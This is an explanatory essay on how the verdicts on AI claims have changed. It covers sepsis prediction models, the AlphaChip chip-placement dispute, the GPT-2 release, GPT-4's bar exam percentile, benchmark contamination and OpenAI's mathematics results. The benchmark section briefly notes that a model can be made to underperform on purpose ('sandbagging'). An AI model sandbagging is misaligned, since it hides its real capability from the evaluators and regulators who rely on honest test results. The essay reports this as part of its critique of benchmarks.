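One competitor to Epic's model is Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system from Duke University in North Carolina. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site, a much narrower range than either version of Epic's model has shown.

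This is good evidence that Sepsis Watch works outside the hospital where Duke developed it, but the researchers included some of its developers. They also tested it only in emergency departments, where prediction seems easiest. When Dutta and colleagues used version 2 of Epic's model to predict sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

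The two systems look closer on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch in Ohio and 0.24 for Epic's version 2 in Boston. The measure depends on how common sepsis is, so these figures cannot show which system is better. A direct comparison would require running both systems on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's two versions.

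### Whether the alerts help patients

The figures above all concern prediction. Even an accurate model could save no lives if hospital staff ignored its alerts or would have treated the same patients just as early without them.

The most favourable mortality figure for Epic's model comes from a 2023 study by John Cull and colleagues, who found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. Dutta and colleagues point out that this before-and-after comparison identified patients by billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases.

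Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 15 die. The next year is the same, except that doctors are more alert to sepsis and also diagnose 50 patients with milder cases, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 15% to 11%, although the hospital has not saved any more lives. An effect like this could account for some or all of the improvement that Cull's team found. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

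Random assignment avoids the problem of changing diagnoses. In a trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care in which doctors saw the model's warning and a pharmacist was notified. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the warning group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

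This is the best evidence that even a weak model can help, at least when a hospital assigns someone to respond to it. But it comes from one small trial at one hospital, and the pharmacists may have contributed as much as the score did. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 affected deaths, and Dutta and colleagues could not have done so because no clinician saw the scores in their study.

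## AlphaChip: a dispute over chip design that replication has not settled

AlphaChip is a Google program that arranges the large components of a computer chip. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers reported that it could match or beat human designers in under six hours. Specialists inside and outside Google soon disputed this, and in the most thorough outside tests, human designers and commercial software usually did better. Google replies that the critics did not run the program properly, and has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own processors. Neither side has persuaded the other, and no revised verdict is widely accepted.

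### How AlphaChip places components

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block can contain a few hundred macros (mostly units of memory) and millions of standard cells, the tiny circuits that perform logical operations. A netlist records which components the wires must connect. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap, the wires are short, signals arrive on time and no area has more wires than it can hold.

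Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated this as a game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward. One round works like this:

1. The program divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 cells by 30.
2. A neural network receives the netlist and the positions of the macros already placed, and gives each permitted grid cell a probability.
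3. The program uses these probabilities to choose a cell for the next macro. It starts with the largest macro and continues until it has placed them all.
4. A simpler method places the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
5. The program calculates the reward and adjusts the network so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely.

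The reward comes only at the end of the round:

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The wirelength here is an estimate. For each group of connected points, the program takes roughly the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. Three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) therefore need about 3 + 5 = 8 units of wire.

This reward is a proxy for the chip's speed and power consumption, which designers measure with commercial software that can take up to 72 hours per layout. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of trials, and running 10,000 evaluations of that length one after another would take 82 years.

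Before the main test, the network was pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The program then ran for up to six hours on each new block.

### The results in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that it had not practised on. One baseline was the layout that Google's engineers had produced over several months for the previous TPU. Another was RePlAce, an academic program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The table counts the blocks on which AlphaChip did better:

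| Measure | Better than the human layout | Better than RePlAce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay of the latest signal | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total delay of all late signals | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, and one tie |
| Area of standard cells | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The paper's abstract described the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That reasonably summarizes most rows of the results table, but total delay was worse than in the human layout on three blocks. RePlAce often used less wire, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for three blocks unusable because of late signals or congestion.

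Early coverage was very favourable. A press release on Nature Asia repeated the paper's claim that the system matched or outperformed human experts in under six hours. The Stack called the work a breakthrough and cited a comment published alongside the paper by Andrew Kahng, a chip design professor at UCSD. The headline of Pollie (2022), *Machine Learning Produces Superhuman Chip Designs*, went further than the paper, which had claimed only that the layouts were comparable or superior.

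### Criticism from inside and outside Google

Another group at Google had doubts and compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, in an unpublished paper, *Stronger Baselines* (2022). An annealing program starts with any complete layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise it, with a probability of exp(−increase/temperature), to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. The temperature falls as the program runs, so the program becomes steadily less likely to keep changes that raise the cost.

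The *Nature* paper's team had also tried annealing and reported that AlphaChip did better. The dissenting group gave the annealing program a better starting layout and more ways to change it, and found that the program usually beat AlphaChip in less time.

Outsiders could not repeat the main *Nature* comparison because Google never released the TPU blocks, just as it had never released the search terms behind Google Flu Trends. Google published code in January 2022, but it supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read. Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and colleagues at UCSD worked out what those parts did and rewrote them. Their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reported significant mismatches between the code and the *Nature* paper. For example, the code required a starting position for every component, which commercial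 software had supplied. The UCSD team also found that annealing, a human designer and commercial software from Cadence outperformed Google's code.

Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the two critical studies with other evidence and argued that the *Nature* paper's conclusions did not stand. Some of the objections need no new experiment:

- The "six hours" left out the 48 hours of pre-training.
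- Five blocks are few, especially since timing results vary a lot from run to run.
- RePlAce is meant to place millions of separate cells, but the *Nature* team gave it cells already grouped into clusters, which could have made its layouts worse.

Markov also reports that the results and the obstacles to replication led Kahng to retract the *Nature* comment in which he had urged others to replicate the work.

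Few of the people in this dispute are neutral. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, which AlphaChip was supposed to have beaten. Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate, and Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip design software. Google's researchers are defending their own paper. These interests are a reason to prefer results that others can check, but they do not show that anyone's measurements are wrong.

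### Google's reply and the journal's inquiry

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 saying it was investigating, and sent the work for a second peer review. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, say that the journal finished this process in April 2024 and found entirely in their favour, and they quote an editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed its note and published an addendum by the original team with more detail about the method.

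Google also gave the program its present name and released a checkpoint, a copy of the network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Critics still wanted results on public designs. Google did not supply any when Communications of the ACM requested them for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*. In that article, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that nobody could call the claims wrong, but that no one outside Google had been able to verify them.

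The inquiry is good evidence that the journal saw no case for retraction, but weaker evidence about which method produces better chips, because the addendum did not compare AlphaChip with its rivals on public designs.

Goldie and colleagues made five main objections to the 2023 UCSD study:

- It omitted pre-training, which they compare to testing Google's Go-playing program on its first ever game.
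- It used 26 processes to collect training data instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early.
- It tested designs for 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing, while Google's blocks were for processes below 7 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer technology, which has different wiring problems.
- It relied on rewritten code, which might contain errors.

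They also complained that the UCSD team had not shared files needed to repeat its own tests, despite more than ten requests.

They also objected to Markov's paper, saying that it cited *Stronger Baselines* as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he had helped write it. If so, the two critical studies he compared were less independent of his views than readers would have assumed. They also complained that he did not disclose his job at Synopsys, but the April 2024 version of his preprint states it in a note about the author.

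The disagreement over AlphaChip's starting positions has since faded. Critics suspected that these positions, which came from commercial software, had given AlphaChip hidden help, and the UCSD team had found that they improved wire length by up to 10% on one design. Google said it used them only to balance the clusters of standard cells, and reported that leaving them out made no difference on a newer TPU block. When the UCSD team repeated its own test with newer code and longer training on a 7-nanometre version of the design, it also found little difference. The *Nature* paper should have mentioned the starting positions, but they probably do not explain AlphaChip's results.

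### The experimenter's regress

In the 1980s the British sociologist Harry Collins described a problem he called the experimenter's regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber announced around 1970 that he had detected them. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, and Weber replied that their detectors were not good enough. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but nobody can know the right result without knowing whether there are waves to detect. Each side can therefore judge the other's experiment by whether it gave the expected answer.

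A similar dispute arose inside Google, where *Stronger Baselines* used TPU blocks and found that annealing beat AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues report that a company committee blocked the paper's publication, partly because another Google team had reproduced AlphaChip's original results. On that reasoning, the paper's worse results for AlphaChip were a sign that the dissenting researchers had run it badly. The committee also had better evidence, since the AlphaChip team had given it short scripts that produced better results than the paper reported for either method. But these comparisons used private blocks, so outsiders cannot check who was right.

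The critics reason in a similar way about Google's baselines. When the *Nature* team found that annealing did worse, the critics concluded that the team had set it up badly. They supported this by publishing an annealing program that does better, and several people outside UCSD have since reproduced its results.

An experimenter can escape the regress by first testing the equipment on a case where both sides agree on the right answer. AlphaChip has one such case in Ariane, an open-source processor design that Google published along with the proxy cost its own runs achieved. The proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better, and Google's best published figure was 0.787. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) reports 0.761 with the released checkpoint, so the team is very unlikely to have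 run AlphaChip badly on this design. Their annealing program got 0.750 and needed about 14% less wire. This is the cleanest comparison so far, but it covers only one fairly easy design. Markov notes that shuffling Ariane's macros barely changes the final results.

### The second outside test

A journal accepted the updated UCSD study in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review. It responds to each of Google's main objections, though not always completely:

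| Google's objection | What the UCSD team changed | What Google could still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pre-training | Started from Google's checkpoint | Google recommends pre-training on the user's own kind of block |
| Too little computing | 256 collecting processes instead of 26, still with 8 GPUs | Google used 512 processes and 16 GPUs |
| Training stopped early | Doubled the length and repeated runs that failed | Some training from scratch still failed |
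| Old technology | Added 7-nanometre designs | Only Ariane came from a commercial 7-nanometre process |
| Rewritten code | Ran Google's code and scored layouts with Google's tool | The team left out the newer method that Google recommends for placing standard cells |

The objection about computing power now looks weak. The *Nature* team used 16 GPUs for up to six hours per block, or at most 96 GPU-hours. The shortest UCSD run from the checkpoint used 8 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 290 GPU-hours. Google engineers had also written in 2022 that an 8-GPU setup gave better results than smaller ones, and had recommended its settings to outside users.

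Pre-training is harder to settle. The Decoder reports that Google recommends pre-training on custom blocks for a particular application. Cheng and colleagues tried their own pre-training with Google's instructions, but it failed on their largest design and on their more varied sets of practice blocks. Google could blame the team's execution while the team blames the instructions, so this part of the regress remains.

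The main test used three open designs, each adapted to three manufacturing technologies, making nine comparisons. The human layouts came from engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and UCSD. The table counts how often each rival beat AlphaChip when it started from Google's checkpoint, as measured by commercial software on the finished layout. The last column shows the computing needed for one design, BlackParrot, at 45 nanometres, counting each GPU as ten ordinary processors:

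| Method | Shorter wires | Less total delay | Processor-hours for BlackParrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human designers | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence software | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2.6 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 896 |
| AlphaChip | – | – | 21,507 |

The human designers and the Cadence software were clearly better than AlphaChip in this test. The result for annealing is more mixed than the critics' summaries suggest, because AlphaChip had less total delay in five of the nine cases. (The paper's text says six, but its table of results shows five.)

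Google was also right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout needed 47.8 metres of wire when the system was trained from scratch and 33.2 metres when it started from the checkpoint, so the 2023 study probably tested a weaker version of the method. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip's layout used more wire than those produced by annealing (28.9 metres), the human designer (25.9) and the Cadence software (23.1).

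The largest problem may be the reward. The human layouts had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's in all nine cases, yet they had less total delay in all nine and shorter wires in seven. So AlphaChip was good at lowering the proxy cost, as Google trained it to do, but this did not reliably produce better chips. In a separate check, Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts that all had a low proxy cost. In a random pair of these, the layout with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires about 70% of the time, but less total delay only about 55%.

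Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that the correlation was weak but positive, and that the critics had looked only at layouts with a low proxy cost. Narrowing the range does tend to weaken a correlation, but designers usually have to choose between good layouts, so that range matters most. The weak proxy is also a problem for some of the critics' evidence, because a win for annealing over AlphaChip on proxy cost alone, as happened on many of the older public circuits, is weak evidence of which finished chip would be better.

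The study's conclusion is well supported for the version of AlphaChip and the chip designs available to outsiders. The study provides weaker evidence of how AlphaChip performs at Google, where engineers can pre-train it on earlier blocks similar to the new ones.

### What use in real chips proves

Google's strongest evidence is that it uses AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next-generation Trillium and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own most advanced chips.

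Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research, which seems unlikely. Goldie and colleagues reply that TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and that it took them a long time to win the chip team's trust. Engineers who had other options kept choosing AlphaChip for more blocks, so its layouts must at least have been good enough to manufacture and sell.

But a layout can be good enough without being the best available. If engineers compared AlphaChip's layout for a block only with their own, the finished chip does not show whether a well-tuned annealing program would have done better. Google also has not said for how many blocks engineers rejected AlphaChip's layout, so a list of successes cannot show whether they accepted nine layouts in ten or one in three.

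Google DeepMind has published comparisons showing that AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire on average than those of Google's own design team, by a margin that grew with each TPU generation. This is fair evidence that AlphaChip beats Google's designers on wire length, though not necessarily on speed or power.

A blind study from May 2020 is more relevant to the dispute. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and that seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. If the programs were equally good, a result as lopsided as the first would occur about one time in 20, and one as lopsided as the second would be very unlikely.

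This is the right kind of experiment, and it is the best reason to think AlphaChip was ahead on Google's own blocks in 2020. But Google has not published the layouts or measurements, and says licence terms forbid public comparisons with the commercial programs. Those programs have also had several years of improvement since the study. Goldie and colleagues do not mention annealing among the methods the study compared.

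### The lawsuit

Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, was a senior engineering manager at Google until the company fired him in March 2022. He sued, claiming that Google had fired him for challenging the *Nature* paper. Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that in July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss his claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation.

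A ruling like this only allows a case to continue. Even a final judgement might depend on why Google fired Chatterjee and leave open whether AlphaChip works. Markov writes that court documents contain allegations of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Public reports do not make clear whether the case has since ended.

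According to Markov, one allegation in the lawsuit is that Google had got better results from commercial software before submitting the paper. This conflicts with Google's account of the blind study, and outsiders can't check either claim without the layouts.

### A test that could settle the matter

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by researchers outside Google that reproduced the *Nature* paper's claims. Work on the general approach continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but says that it needs too many trials to learn. The title suggests that some researchers still regard expert-level layouts as a goal.

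Another replication by the critics would probably not end the argument, because Google could again object to how they ran AlphaChip. A more decisive test would have each side run its own method. A neutral organiser would choose blocks that nobody had trained on, including some from Google and some from other companies, all for modern manufacturing. Every team would get the same inputs, the same practice blocks and the same limits on time and computing. The organiser would then finish the layouts with the same commercial software, and experts who did not know who had made them would rank them. Everyone would have to agree beforehand on how to weigh speed, power and wire length. Otherwise, each side could pick the measure on which it did best.

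The test would also need enough blocks. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win on all blocks in a five-block test about one time in 16. In a 20-block test, one of them will win by 15 to 5 or better only about one time in 24.

Chip researchers already hold contests with hidden designs. Markov describes one on macro placement in 2023, in which the top six teams all used traditional methods and Google did not take part. That contest is weak evidence about AlphaChip, partly because it penalised slow programs. For a better one, Google would have to let outsiders evaluate layouts of some of its blocks, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and software companies would have to let the results be published. Such a contest would show whether AlphaChip now outperforms its rivals. To find out whether the 2021 paper was right at the time, someone would have to run the rival programs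 of that period on the original five blocks, which only Google can provide.

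## Language models: withheld releases, exam scores and mathematics claims

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A large one can answer questions, write essays and prove theorems. The systems in the earlier cases each did one job, so testing that job was a reasonable way to start assessing them. No single test covers everything a language model can do, and its reputation depends heavily on which results make the news.

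Later evidence changed the verdicts on three widely reported announcements from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2019 it withheld a model because people might misuse it. In 2023 it announced that another model had scored "around the top 10%" on the bar exam. In October 2025 its staff said that a third had solved open problems in mathematics, though little can be inferred about the models of 2026 from the correction to that claim.

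### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of its network), and OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages. Given a few opening sentences, it could continue in a matching style for several paragraphs. The best-known sample is a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which took ten tries to produce.

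AI laboratories often published their trained models so that others could use and check them, but OpenAI released only a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, acknowledged that the decision might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

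Headline writers turned this into an AI "too dangerous to release", and many researchers found the idea ridiculous. GPT-2 often drifted off topic, and OpenAI itself mentioned that the model had written about fires burning under water. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results.

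OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, and the full model on 5 November. By then, withholding the full model had less effect, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had published their own replication of it in August. They estimated that the replication took about $50,000 worth of computing.

### What OpenAI had found by November 2019

Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI and several partner institutions published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* alongside the full GPT-2 model. They had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the team had not found anyone doing it.

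Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. The full model's stories averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda for their ideology.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this was not good enough for use on its own. When few posts are machine-written, even a detector this accurate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2. The detector then flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written.

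The finding about misuse is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI published it on the day it released the full model, so the finding mostly concerned smaller versions. The team also couldn't expect to detect all misuse, since competent propagandists don't disclose their methods. Withholding the full model may itself have prevented misuse, although that explanation is less convincing for the last few months, when the copy from Brown was available.

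### The forecast and the precedent

The years after November 2019 are a better test, because anyone could download GPT-2 for free. OpenAI's weaker claim, that people could misuse the model, was correct. In late 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for low-income people. He submitted them to a US government website, where they made up more than half of all comments, then told officials and withdrew them. In a survey, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell his fake comments from real ones.

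But no one seems to have documented a large harmful campaign that depended on GPT-2. If OpenAI was claiming that releasing this model would do serious damage, the critics were right.

OpenAI's forecast of misuse was somewhat more accurate for GPT-2's successors. In May 2024, about five years after the forecast, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models to write or translate posts. It said none of them appeared to have gained much of an audience by using the models.

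Sceptics cite OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a false alarm, usually when another company says its new model is dangerous. Researchers who study how to publish AI safely view the decision more favourably, because OpenAI showed that a laboratory could release a model in stages and study its effects in between. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so mistakes in trying this approach were unlikely to do much damage.

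The precedent of withholding a model has drawbacks whether or not the forecast was right. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next model, only through a paid service in 2020, so restricting access now served its commercial interest as well as caution. Outsiders cannot fully check a model they cannot obtain, a problem that also arose with Google's mammography software and its chip designs.

Laboratories still withhold models. Markianos and Choo reported in *Following: OpenAI taps the brakes* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled a new model that September over safety fears. GPT-2's harmlessness is very weak evidence that such a model is safe, because the newer model can do far more. But a company's decision to withhold a model doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, so outsiders need to know what the company's tests found.

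### GPT-4 and the top 10% of the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to license lawyers. It is scored out of 400, with half the points for multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. GPT-4 got 298, enough to pass in every state that used the exam. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

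Eric Martínez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, published in 2024. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. Martínez found that a score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile of results from the February exam in Illinois. But many people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July, and they score much lower on average than first-time takers.

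A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that GPT-4 beats 62% of first-time takers, as Martínez estimates, and 95% of repeat takers, which is an invented figure. In a July exam with 80% first-time takers, it would beat

0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 95% ≈ 69%

of the group. In a February exam with only 20% first-time takers, it would beat

0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 95% ≈ 88%.

GPT-4 gives the same answers and gets the same mark in both cases. Martínez's estimates for four real comparison groups were roughly these:

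| Compared with | Whole exam | Written part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February takers | Near the 90th percentile | – |
| July takers | Below the 69th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last row is lower because it leaves out everyone who failed, all of whom scored below GPT-4. If 27 of every 100 first-time takers fail, GPT-4 beats 62 − 27 = 35 of the 73 who pass, or 48%. Compared with people who went on to become lawyers, its overall result was about average and its written answers were poor.

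The right baseline depends on the comparison. People who passed are the best baseline for comparing GPT-4 with new lawyers, and first-time takers are better for comparing it with law graduates. February takers are hard to defend for either purpose. OpenAI's phrase "test takers" gave readers no hint that the choice mattered.

Martínez also checked GPT-4's score of 298. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the written one, partly because the essay graders did not follow the exam board's procedure. His percentiles are also uncertain, because the board does not publish complete results for each group and he had to make statistical assumptions. But they would have to be badly wrong for the original top 10% claim to be correct. The revised verdict, that GPT-4 could pass but was not an outstanding candidate, has held up.

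The bar exam percentile applies only to a model from 2023, and even a correct percentile would not show whether the model could do a lawyer's work. A person who passes the exam has usually spent three years at law school and learned many things it does not cover, including that lawyers must not invent cases. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. A bar exam would not have revealed this fault, because candidates do not have to look up real cases.

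### Contaminated benchmarks and doubtful ones

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Language models learn from so much of the internet that it is hard to keep test questions out of their training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out 60% of the rest would score 72, but it would score 60 on a new test of the same difficulty.

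In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones, which it could not have seen in training. The samples were small, but memorisation is the obvious explanation for so large a difference.

Contamination does not always raise scores much. In 2024 researchers led by Hugh Zhang of Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular primary-school-level test. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the best models did nearly as well on them as on the old ones. Critics who assume that a leading model's score is all memory therefore also need evidence.

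A benchmark free of contamination can still measure the wrong thing, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings published from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them in 2023 or later. The faults it covers include badly documented data, companies that tune their models to the test, and safety benchmarks on which a model scores better simply because it is more capable in general. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

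The review covers only studies that set out to criticise benchmarks, so it can't show how many benchmarks are bad. It also explains why their quality matters beyond marketing. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which might give a company a reason to prefer a low score.

One obvious remedy is to keep the test questions secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this with a simulated market of six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers did. Hiding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

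This result comes from a simulated market, and Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. Its main lesson is plausible even without the simulation. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't make the questions more like the work customers want done.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them and their status on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published.

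Weil deleted the post and other OpenAI researchers corrected theirs. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun mocked it. The mathematician Terence Tao drew attention to GPT-5's actual accomplishment, which was searching the literature well. This is useful because an old solution can be in an obscure journal or use different terms from the question.

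Weil mistakenly treated Bloom's list as a reliable record of what mathematicians knew. The proofs were sound, and the claim was overturned only because it misstated their origin.

In this episode, language models retrieved existing mathematics rather than creating it, but newer models soon produced new results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By September another internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

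### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of the strongest results, about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at each edge that gets steadily thinner with height. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would get "an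 instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372, or about 234, had claimed full solutions, which is 6% of the problems the model tried. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so 6% is not as poor a result as it would be in an exam. The low rate matters mainly to someone who wants to know how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

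The next day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its procedure, including the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted. His stronger points are that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and that success in a field where a computer can check the answers does not show that the model would do as well elsewhere.

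OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the fatal errors found in the first few days. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a passage quoted by the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release. An error in one manuscript can also affect others that rely on it. For example, the model's 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results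 from the same release.

### What a computer can check

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, and a sign error in a skipped step can go unnoticed. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow.

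In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after several years of work, said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 AI agents at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

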